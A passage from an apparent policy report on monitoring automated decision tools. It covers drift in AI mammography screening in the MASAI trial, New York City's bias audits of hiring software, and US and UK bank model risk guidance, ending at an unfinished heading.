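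Some tumours grow quickly after a normal mammogram, so not every interval cancer is a mistake. According to Lång and colleagues, earlier studies found that about 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs at the previous screening. If that holds for MASAI, radiologists overlooked roughly 16 to 25 visible tumours among the 82 interval cancers in the AI group.

Radiologists re-examine earlier mammograms to tell missed cancers from new tumours. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two radiologists examined the previous mammograms of 429 women with interval cancer and classified each as a true negative, minimal signs or a false negative. Reviewers who know that a woman developed cancer will find suspicious signs more easily, so mixing in mammograms from women who stayed healthy would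 make the review fairer. Lång told AuntMinnie in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the MASAI team is now reviewing the interval cancers in its trial.

The audit takes about two years because an overlooked tumour may not cause symptoms until shortly before the next screening. If auditors stopped counting after six months, they would mostly see the fastest-growing cancers. Registries also need time to record diagnoses, so the MASAI team allowed another six months. British women are screened only every three years, so a British study of Google's screening AI needed 39 months of follow-up. In MASAI, almost five years passed between the first woman's screening and the final results. A fault introduced by a software update could affect tens of thousands of women before interval cancers revealed it.

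### How far the results carry

All the MASAI images came from one manufacturer's mammography machines, one AI product scored them, and 16 radiologists at a single unit read them. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years' experience. Less experienced radiologists might be more easily swayed by a low score, and Lång and colleagues expect the requirements for reading alone to need revision. The researchers didn't collect data on race or ethnicity. Swedish radiologists recall few women, about 2% in this trial compared with 4% in the British study.

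MASAI introduced AI scores, AI marks and fewer second readings together, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the results. A programme that bought the software but hid the scores, or let one radiologist read everything, would be using a method that MASAI didn't test. To separate some of these effects, the team plans to run the AI on the double-reading group's images and compare how radiologists did with and without its advice.

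### Drift after a change of machine

Screening programmes replace their machines and update the machines' software, and either change can affect the images and so alter an AI's scores. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. The system would have recalled 6.3% of women screened on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those screened on a newer Hologic model.

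The researchers then ran the system silently at 12 London sites, so it scored new mammograms without affecting anyone's care. They had set the recall threshold using mammograms from about 2016, and it was far too sensitive for images from 2023. The AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After two weeks, the researchers adjusted the threshold. The AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, against 4.7% for the human readers at both services. The target was a difference of at most two percentage points, which one service still missed by about three points.

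The system still ranked women with cancer above women without it about as well as before. Changing the threshold helped because the scores had shifted relative to it. Kelly and colleagues attribute the drift partly to newer machines, but the human readers and the mix of cases had also changed.

A downward drift in scores is more dangerous than an upward one, because radiologists notice extra work but can mistake fewer alarms for an improvement. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran another commercial AI on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of machine. With the same threshold for all three, the AI flagged 23.5% of the images from a Siemens machine but only 5% of those from a Philips machine. It missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips images, compared with 2 of 62 on the Siemens images.

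A separate threshold for the Philips machine reduced those 12 misses to 8, which is still poor. Blum and colleagues conclude that a programme may have to stop using an AI on a particular machine. They also note that the AI was licensed for all three machines and that the programme hadn't known about the differences. In a MASAI-style design, if a machine lowered the AI's scores, more women would have their mammograms read by only one radiologist, and the programme might report this as a reduction in workload.

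### Sweden's rollout

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already started using AI-supported screening. Sjödin (2025) listed at least six that planned to introduce it, including Skåne, where the trial took place. Lång, who led MASAI, told the university that starting is fairly easy because a region basically only has to connect the software to its existing IT systems. The British and Swiss results suggest that checking the scores on local machines takes more work than installing the software. Lång has also called for continuous monitoring to learn how the effects differ between regions and over time.

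Region Skåne (2024) published an opinion from its advisory council that rated the quality of the evidence as low to moderate and stressed the need for systematic follow-up. That was before the final MASAI results. National guidance has been slower to develop. AI Sweden describes a preliminary study, planned for April 2025 to April 2026, to help the National Board of Health and Welfare develop guidelines and indicators. Britain's screening programme still requires two human readers. In February 2025 its government announced EDITH, a trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to ESMO Daily Reporter's *Will AI reshape breast cancer screening?*

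### What to monitor, and how often

The MASAI team monitored the recall rate throughout the trial instead of waiting for interval cancers. A drop below 2.1%, the clinic's rate before the trial, could mean that radiologists were missing cancers. The team also set a safety limit in advance, which allowed it to halt the trial if screening in the AI group found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women. At the interim check, screening in that group had found 6.1 per 1,000.

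A routine programme can combine fast and slow measures in the same way. The table applies MASAI's rates to a programme that screens 1,000 women a week, or 50,000 a year. The last column gives the range in which each figure would fall about 95% of the time if only chance caused it to vary.

| Measure | Review | Expected number | Normal range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations with a score of 10 | Weekly | 72 | 56–88 |
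| Women recalled | Monthly | 91 | 72–110 |
| Cancers found at screening | Quarterly | 83 | 65–101 |
| Interval cancers | Yearly, about two years after screening | 78 | 60–95 |

The scores are the best early warning because they are plentiful and available at once, but they don't show whether the AI is right, so the programme also needs the slower measures. Even a full year of interval cancers could hide a 20% increase. MASAI needed over 100,000 women to test for a margin of that size. Regions would therefore learn more by pooling their interval cancers than by studying them separately. Kelly and colleagues found that the mix of women screened varied widely from week to week, so real ranges will be somewhat wider than these.

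The programme should track scores separately for each machine, because a fault in one can go unnoticed in the total. The figure for a machine that screens 250 women a week is less precise, but a difference as large as the one between the Swiss machines would still be obvious, because the number of flagged examinations would fall from about 59 a week to 12 or 13.

Known changes should be tested before they take effect. The MASAI team is storing the trial's mammograms so that it can rerun them through new versions of the AI and compare the scores with what happened to the women. This tests AI updates well but can't detect a problem with a new mammography machine, since the stored images all came from the old ones. For a new machine, the programme could have the AI score images for a few weeks without letting the scores affect the reading, while two radiologists read every image, as they would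 without AI.

### Who can suspend the tool

Lång and colleagues specify the detection rate at which the trial could stop, but they don't say who would have made the decision. A routine programme should name someone, and the obvious choice is the radiologist in charge of screening, who can judge the medical risk and assign a second reader the same day. The technicians who maintain the machines should have to report every update to that person, and any radiologist should be able to ask for a pause. The AI's provider can help find the cause of a problem, but it shouldn't decide whether screening continues with its product.

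Suspending the AI is practical here because the programme can return to double reading, which MASAI's radiologists already used whenever the AI failed to produce a score. In a programme screening 1,000 women a week, this would add about 920 readings a week, or around 18 hours of radiologists' time at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. A programme can probably find those hours for a month, but only if it hasn't cut its staff to match the lower workload. Suspending the AI on one machine would add fewer readings.

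The programme also has to decide what to do about the women it has already cleared. If scores had been too low for four weeks, about 3,700 women would have had only one reader. A second radiologist could read all their images in roughly 75 hours, and any cancers found would be treated perhaps a year or more earlier than if they had gone unnoticed until symptoms appeared or the next screening.

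## Hiring in New York City: a yearly bias audit required by law

An employer, unlike a cancer screening programme, almost never finds out whether it was right to turn someone away. New York City therefore requires a simpler check of hiring software, an audit that compares how often a tool favours applicants of each sex, race and ethnicity. The city passed this requirement as *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and began enforcing it in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

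### Audit, publication and notice

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", software that scores, classifies or ranks people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. An employer may use one only if it meets three conditions:

- An independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year.
- The employer has published a summary of the results on its website, along with the date it started using the tool.
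- The employer has told candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

An employer can meet the notice requirement with a general notice on its careers page. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the law doesn't require the employer to offer one. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

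*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that the law doesn't require employers to act on a bad audit result. An employer could publish bad figures and keep using the tool. But other laws still prohibit discrimination, so the published figures could help someone sue.

### The impact ratio

Suppose a tool screens 200 men and 200 women for a sales job and advances 80 of the men and 60 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so for women it is

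$$\frac{0.30}{0.40} = 0.75.$$

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb and doesn't settle whether an employer broke the law. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

Auditors calculate the ratio for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for the 14 combinations of the two. Some of these groups are tiny. In the city's own worked example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, a ratio of 0.79 compared with White men. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rules don't require a margin of error, which would show readers how uncertain such ratios are. They let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some misleading figures, but a tool could then disadvantage a small group for years without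 the published results showing it.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool chose the right people. With enough applicants, a tool that picked names at random would score close to 1.00, and so would one that advanced the best 40% of men and the worst 40% of women. A ratio of 0.75 could be harmless if a smaller share of the women than of the men who applied held a licence that the job legally requires. To find out whether the tool chose well, the employer would have to re-examine a sample of applications, including rejected ones, or check whether the tool's scores predict performance at work.

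For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Few employers advance exactly half of their applicants, so this measure can be badly misleading. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the published ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.33.

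The required audit doesn't cover age or disability. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a tutoring company that settled a federal case over software that allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. A New York audit of that software might have found a small gap between the sexes, but it wouldn't have had to report that the software was rejecting applicants because of their age.

### Exempt if a person keeps discretion

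The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. The city's rule limits that phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

An employer that gives equal weight to an AI score, a manager's rating and a written test is therefore exempt. Even with equal weights, the AI score will largely determine the ranking if managers give nearly everyone a 7 or 8 out of 10 while the AI's scores range from 1 to 10.

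An employer is harder to classify if its recruiter may interview anyone but reads only the 50 highest-scoring of 500 applications. There is a good argument that the tool alone rejected the other 450. But the employer is the first to decide whether the law applies, and it can say that a recruiter makes every decision. The heart-sound trial showed that people can give up correct judgements to follow an AI even when they are free to disagree with it, so a recruiter's involvement can exempt a tool from the audit without protecting applicants from the tool's errors.

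Two employers can use the same software but have different duties, because those duties depend on how each employer describes its hiring process. Someone who applies to both may find an audit at only one.

### What a missing audit means

For the study *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Among the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

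The other employers may still have been following the law. Some may not have used such a tool, others may have decided that theirs was exempt, and a few may have put the audit where the students didn't find it. Employers can also send their notices by email instead of posting them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others were required to. When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

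Some employers had probably hidden bad results. Audit firms interviewed for a companion study said that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to publish them. This may have been rational, because a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more than the $547,500 that an employer would owe if fined $1,500 every day for a year. The city may also never impose a fine, while any rejected applicant's lawyer could download a published audit and use it as evidence.

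The published audits are a poor guide to hiring tools in general. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the study were below 0.8, but auditors said in the interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that benchmark.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

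In their collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The earlier study found that 2.3% of ratios were below 0.8, but most of the difference could come from counting audits instead of individual ratios. A full audit has 23 ratios. If each had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 40% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. All the low ratios in the collection appeared in comparisons by race or by race and sex together, so an audit of sex alone would have missed them.

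The data behind the ratios are often weak. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected $s$ of the $n$ applicants known to belong to a group, and $x$ applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate must lie between

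$$\frac{s}{n+x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{s+x}{n+x}.$$

In the city's worked example, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.84, and there are 250 unknown applicants. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would be 0.51 if the tool rejected them all and 1.27 if it selected them all, though both extremes are very unlikely. Under the worst-case assumption, 70% of the published ratios that the researchers could test might really be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, the figure would still be 28%.

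An auditor may also pool data from several employers, and an employer that already uses the tool can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed any of its own data. Suppose one employer's tool advances 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.50, while the other employers in the pool advance 40% of 4,900 men and the same share of 4,900 women. The pooled ratio is 0.99, and the first employer can publish it as its own. Pooling can also hide differences between jobs, because the employers need not have used the tool for similar positions. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of tools that pass bias audits but still discriminate by race and role.

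When there aren't enough real applicants, auditors may use test data, for which the city set no standards. About 16% of the reports used test data. In some of these, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Such an audit can't reveal anything about the tool, because the tool didn't produce the scores.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The rule disqualifies auditors who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, who work for the employer or the vendor, or who have a financial interest in either. But the employer or the vendor still hires the auditor, and the city doesn't approve or license auditors. An employer that dislikes one auditor's methods can look for another. Gerchick and colleagues call this "opinion shopping" but don't estimate how common it is.

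One auditor in their collection stated whether each tool had "passed", even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, or its clients may have chosen not to publish failed audits. Because readers can't tell which, they have enough reason to discount the passes.

The law also puts no duty on the vendor, which knows the tool because it built it and often holds the data. The employer must make sure that an audit took place. European law puts duties on both the providers of hiring systems and the employers that use them. Letting the vendor commission one audit for all its customers saves money, but it encourages the pooling that hides an individual employer's results.

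Local Law 144 also does not require regular checks of the auditors' work, like the federal reviews of states' unemployment audits. The city could assign auditors at random, collect employers' fees itself, and have a second auditor repeat some of the calculations from the original data. An auditor would then have no reason to please the employer, though employers would pay more and wait longer for their audits.

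### How the city checked employers

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In June 2025 its commissioner told the City Council that the department hadn't received many (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She said the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, that the previous administration had given it no new resources for the law, and that it would continue an "education-first approach".

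That December the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the enforcement ineffective. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. State auditors made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The small number of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were complying. Applicants are also unlikely to complain if nobody tells them that software rejected them.

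The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems. Some of these may not have been violations, but a few borderline calls can't explain a gap this large. According to DLA Piper, the department's staff judged possible violations without using the department's own enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office. Better routing of complaints wouldn't have fixed these missed problems, because the staff already had the documents.

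The department agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff across its divisions, write down its procedures, and interview employers or ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. The interviews and demonstrations could be the most valuable change, because an inspector who watches a recruiter work through a list of applications can see whether anyone reads the low-scoring ones. The inspector can't learn that from documents on a website.

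### Enforcement in 2026

The department has since become much more aggressive in general. Mayor Zohran Mamdani chose Samuel Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run it. Before taking office, Mamdani blamed unenforced laws on a lack of money and planned to double the department's funding, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Mamdani Appoints Pro-Labor Lawyer to Run Worker Protection Agency* (2025). By November the department had more staff and a new research and analytics division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

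The cases publicised so far have concerned other laws. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency accused of charging job seekers illegal fees, and a settlement of over $5 million with food delivery platforms. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they wrote in 2025, and no fine under it appears to have become public by early December 2026. This may change, as The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy, set out in a speech in the autumn, emphasises enforcing existing laws.

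Council Member Julie Won has proposed an AI oversight office inside the department, which would take complaints from people who think an algorithm wrongly excluded them (Hoodline, *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms*, 2026). Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has directly prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required notice to workers (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), so an employer there can't satisfy the law just by publishing a bad result.

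### Yearly audits or audits after a change

A fixed yearly audit is easy to enforce because an inspector only has to check the date of the last audit. It can also detect problems that arise without any change to the software, even if nobody has noticed what changed. For example, a new advertising campaign might attract different applicants.

A vendor can retrain its tool the day after an audit, and the rules don't specify how much a tool may change before it needs another audit. If a harmful update is equally likely on any day of the year, the next audit is on average six months away. By then, an employer that screens 2,000 applicants a month would have put about 12,000 people through the changed tool.

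Even the next audit may not show whether a tool has changed. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of these appeared to use data from the same period as the year before, which would prevent them from detecting any later change. The reports also lacked version numbers, so when a ratio moved, readers couldn't tell whether the tool or the applicants had changed.

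The vendor can answer that question with an audit triggered by an update. Before releasing a new version, the vendor runs last year's applications through it, much as the MASAI team plans to do with stored mammograms. If the old version advanced 38% of the women and 40% of the men, and the new one advances 30% of the same women and 40% of the same men, the ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.75. Since the applicants are identical, the update must have caused the drop, and the vendor learns this before the new version affects anyone.

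Triggered audits depend on somebody declaring a change. Employers often won't know that the vendor has updated its software, and vendors have a reason to call every update minor. Employers can also alter a tool's effect without changing the software, by raising the score needed for an interview or by using a tool meant for hiring salespeople to hire warehouse staff. Given how employers have used their discretion over whether the law applies to them, relying on their judgement of what counts as a change would be unwise.

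The better rule is probably to keep the yearly deadline and add three triggers: a new version, a new cut-off score and a new type of job. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that each audit carry a version number and that employers register it with the enforcing agency before using the tool. An inspector could then compare the version in use with the registered one, which is almost as easy as checking a date. For small updates, the rerun on old applications could be enough, with a full audit only if a ratio falls noticeably.

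Neither schedule would affect an employer that considers itself exempt. *Null Compliance*, as Consumer Reports summarises it, proposes defining covered tools by their function, so that any software that ranks applicants would need an audit, however much discretion the recruiter keeps. Some employers would then pay for audits of little value because their tools hardly affect decisions. But the city could treat a missing audit as a violation without first having to establish how much recruiters rely on the tool.

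## US banks: separating those who build, use, validate and audit a model

Employers in New York have a conflict of interest because they choose and pay the auditors who test their hiring tools. Large banks have a similar conflict, because the people who know a credit model best either built it or profit from the loans it approves. In 2011, US regulators asked banks to have other employees check each model and to give those employees enough influence to get it changed. In April 2026, the regulators replaced that guidance with a version that leaves more to each bank's judgement.

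### Who does what

A model here is a method that turns data into a quantitative estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, defines model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. An accurate model can therefore be risky if the bank applies it to borrowers it wasn't designed for.

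A large bank typically divides the work among five groups:

- Developers build the model, test it, and document it well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works.
- The business owner, such as the head of personal lending, uses the model and is responsible for the results.
- Validators check whether the model works. They generally neither built it nor use it, and they have no stake in the answer.
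- Internal auditors check whether everyone else follows the bank's policies and whether those policies are effective, without repeating the validation.
- The board of directors decides how much model risk the bank will tolerate.

SR 11-7 allowed developers and users to do some of the validation if an independent person reviewed their work critically and did further checks. That is reasonable, since developers often know best how to test their own model.

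### A model that predicted 2.0% defaults and got 3.1%

Suppose a US bank with $60 billion in assets makes 10,000 personal loans in one quarter, averaging $10,000 each. Its model predicts that 200 of the borrowers (2.0%) will default within a year, but 310 (3.1%) do.

Comparing predictions with what happened is called outcomes analysis. The analyst must first rule out chance. By the margin-of-error formula used for the unemployment audits, the default rate would fall between about 1.7% and 2.3% in 95% of quarters if borrowers defaulted independently. The real range is wider, because a recession pushes many borrowers into default at once. But the observed 3.1% is far above 2.3%, and also above the 2.5% at which the bank had set its alert. The alert goes to the validators as well as the head of lending, because the head of lending might otherwise be tempted to wait another quarter.

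The validators split the loans by where they came from:

| Source | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | 7,000 | 140 | 147 | 2.1% |
| Online broker | 3,000 | 60 | 163 | 5.4% |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 310 | 3.1% |

The model still works for branch customers, so a weak economy is an unlikely explanation. The developers built it using data from branch loans, for which staff check each applicant's payslip. The lending department later began accepting applications from a broker and never told the validators. The broker's customers type in their own income.

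Under SR 11-7, senior managers were responsible for limiting the damage in such a case, for instance by restricting the model's use or adjusting its output. Here the chief risk officer does both, over the objections of the head of lending. The model no longer approves broker applications automatically, and a loan officer must verify the income on each one. For the broker loans already made, the finance department multiplies the predicted default rate by 2.7 so the bank sets aside enough money for losses. Bankers call this an overlay. It should be temporary because it is crude and treats borrowers who stated their income correctly like those who exaggerated it.

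The developers then rebuild the model using broker applications with verified incomes. The head of lending puts the new version into use only after the validators have tested it on loans that the developers haven't seen.

Meanwhile the internal auditors investigate how the broker loans got through. They find that the bank's policy required validation before any new use of a model, but the lending department could add a new source of applications without anyone's approval. They recommend a technical lock and check whether the bank has put other models to new uses without validation. The board gets a report on the losses, the cause and any similar cases.

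All this happens late. Broker customers had 103 more defaults than predicted, and if the bank loses $6,000 per default, that is about $620,000 for one quarter's loans. The bank made another four quarters of loans while it waited for the result, so the unexpected losses could reach $3 million even if it stopped lending that day. Tracking missed payments after three months would have given an earlier warning. Checking a few hundred of the broker's applicants against their payslips before launch would probably have been cheaper still.

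### Effective challenge

Regulators call the validators' work "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who can find a model's faults and get them fixed. Under SR 11-7, effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. Its 2026 replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), lists expertise, independence and the standing to bring about change.

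The validator at the invented bank could have failed to meet any of these conditions. One without the expertise to split the loans by source might have blamed the economy. One who reported to the head of lending might have found the cause and played it down. One without standing could have written an excellent report that the bank ignored, and the broker loans would have continued for another six months. Michigan's policy chief said his advice on the fraud rules was similarly ignored.

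Replacing "incentives" with "independence" loses something, because a validator can work in a separate department and still have little reason to look for faults if her manager rates her on how quickly she signs models off. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, suggests rewarding overseers for the quality of their decisions. A bank would do well to require both.

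SR 11-7 treated the actions that follow a validation as one sign of its quality. But if a validation team hasn't restricted or changed a model in three years, the bank can't tell from that record whether the models it reviewed were excellent or the team has no influence. The bank could find out by occasionally giving the team a model with a known flaw, much as airports test screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

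### The inventory and vendors' models

A model inventory is a list of a bank's models with the information needed to judge their risks. The entry for the invented credit model would name its owner, its approved use ("personal loans to branch customers"), its inputs, its limitations and the date of its last validation. The entry should also list the models that depend on this one. If the bank's loss forecasts use the predicted default rate, the same mistake makes the bank set aside too little money, and a validator who looked only at the credit model would miss this.

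An inventory is useful only if someone compares it with what the bank does. The credit model's entry still described its approved use correctly, but 30% of the loans fell outside that use. An auditor could have found this by comparing the entry with a list of recent loans.

SR 11-7 said banks should include recently retired models in their model inventories. SR 26-2 describes the inventory as common industry practice and mentions only models in use or under development. Retired models still matter in lending, because a bank may spend years collecting on loans it approved with a model it has since retired.

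Many banks buy models from vendors, who may refuse to reveal the code, the data or the method. SR 26-2 applies the same principles to these models. The bank or an outside party should validate the product, and the bank should document any changes it makes to fit its own business. If the invented model had come from a vendor, the bank could still have compared predictions with defaults and split the loans by source. But it couldn't have rebuilt the model, so it would have had to restrict it, keep the overlay or find another vendor. SR 26-2 is stricter here than New York's hiring law, which lets an employer rely on an audit that mostly reflects other employers' applicants.

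Outcomes analysis can't detect mistaken refusals such as Ana's, whether the bank built the model or bought it. The official definition of model risk has narrowed from adverse consequences in general to "adverse financial consequences". The agencies do mention flawed decisions as a possible result, but a validator who applied the definition literally could ignore errors that harm applicants but don't cost the bank money. Other laws, such as those against lending discrimination, cover some of those errors.

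### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve issued SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026 together with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of review | At least yearly for each model | Varies with the model's purpose, method, changes and data |
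| Main audience | All banks the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to size and model use | Banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Independence | Validators generally don't build or use the model | Depends on the rigour of the review more than on the organisation chart |
| Status | Supervisory expectations | Non-compliance alone brings no supervisory criticism |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

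Under SR 26-2, how rigorously a bank validates a model and how often it produces monitoring reports depend partly on the model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model affects the bank's business and can be measured, for example, by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is a matter of judgement. A model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement generally counts as riskier than one that doesn't. A bank may do little more with a model it considers immaterial than list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

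The change is smaller than it looks in the table. Materiality already mattered in 2011, and the yearly review checked whether the model was working and the existing validation was sufficient, which didn't necessarily mean validating the model from scratch. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the agency had already told community banks in 2025 that they needn't validate models every year. Regulators can still act against a bank if its poor management of model risk breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe.

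SR 26-2 excludes generative AI. If a US bank used a language model to read payslips and a statistical model to score applicants, the guidance would cover only the scoring model, although an error in either could lead to the same wrong refusal. The guidance also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, which largely describes Cigna's PxDx.

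In November the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI, which it now calls "super intelligence" following a recent executive order. The framework suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much power to act the bank has given it, and the degree of human oversight. Simple software that can start payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This seems a better test than technical complexity, since Michigan's MiDAS was only a set of rules but could take people's tax refunds. However, the framework creates no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

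### The case for flexibility

If every model must be reviewed yearly, validators spend too much of their limited time on models that hardly matter. Suppose a bank has 300 models and every review takes equally long. A yearly rule requires 300 reviews a year. If the bank instead reviews its 30 most material models twice a year, another 90 yearly and the other 180 every three years, it needs $60 + 90 + 60 = 210$ reviews a year, which is 30% less work.

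A fixed cycle also works badly for some models. RiskTemplate (2026), a risk management blog, says validation teams were applying yearly reviews to models that updated in real time, and that banks couldn't get clear answers on whether a language model counted as a model. It quotes Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, as saying the old guidance had "created a great deal of regulatory uncertainty" and hurt innovation. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI, according to Campbell's *Bowman: Low-risk AI usage should get lighter regulatory touch* (2026).

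Generative AI is still supervised even though the guidance excludes it. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reports that examiners ask about AI governance, vendors and kill switches in routine examinations. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have useful tools. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, says that banks must still manage the risks.

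### The case against it

The bank itself decides which models are material, and a model wrongly judged minor gets less of the scrutiny that might reveal the mistake. If the invented credit model started with a small portfolio of branch loans, the bank could have scheduled it for review every three years. The broker loans would have made it far more material, but only someone who knew about them could have reclassified it. Monitoring might still catch the problem, but it would be safer to reassess a model's materiality whenever its loan volume grows by, say, a quarter or it gets a new source of applicants, and to set a maximum interval between reviews even for minor models.

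An examiner can also spot a missing yearly review easily, but has to argue about materiality to question a three-year interval. A validator who wanted to restrict a profitable model could once warn that examiners would object if the bank ignored her. That warning is weaker when examiners don't criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance.

Some politicians want stricter rules. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap other recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that attorneys general want Congress to reverse the agencies' decision to leave agentic AI out of their guidance.

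On balance, basing the frequency of reviews on materiality is sensible, provided the validators, not the model's owner, decide how material the model is. The regulators' promise not to criticise banks is harder to defend, because they could have dropped the yearly rule and still criticised a bank that ignored effective challenge altogether.

### A named manager in the UK

An opinion article in American Banker asks whether a bank could immediately name an individual, rather than a committee or department, who is accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes. Under SR 26-2, sound practice includes identifying the people responsible for key activities such as development and validation, but the guidance doesn't call for one person to be accountable for all of them.

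In Britain, under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), in effect since May 2024, a bank must assign responsibility for its overall model risk framework to the most appropriate holder or holders of senior management functions. The principles apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. They cover vendors' models and, in principle, any technology.

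The UK also lets the frequency of validation vary with the tier a bank assigns to each model. The main difference from the US is the named manager. According to Deloitte, this person may delegate some of the work but remains accountable and must attest every year that the bank complies. JD Supra adds that the bank must update its self-assessment at least yearly, and that the manager is responsible for carrying out plans to fix any shortcomings.

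A British manager who must sign a yearly attestation would find it harder than Michigan's director did to say that she knew of no problems, because she would have had to ask about them. But the attestation is only as reliable as what her staff tell her. If the invented bank were British, its manager could have signed in good faith while the lending department kept quiet about the broker.

### Officials' doubts about a human in the loop

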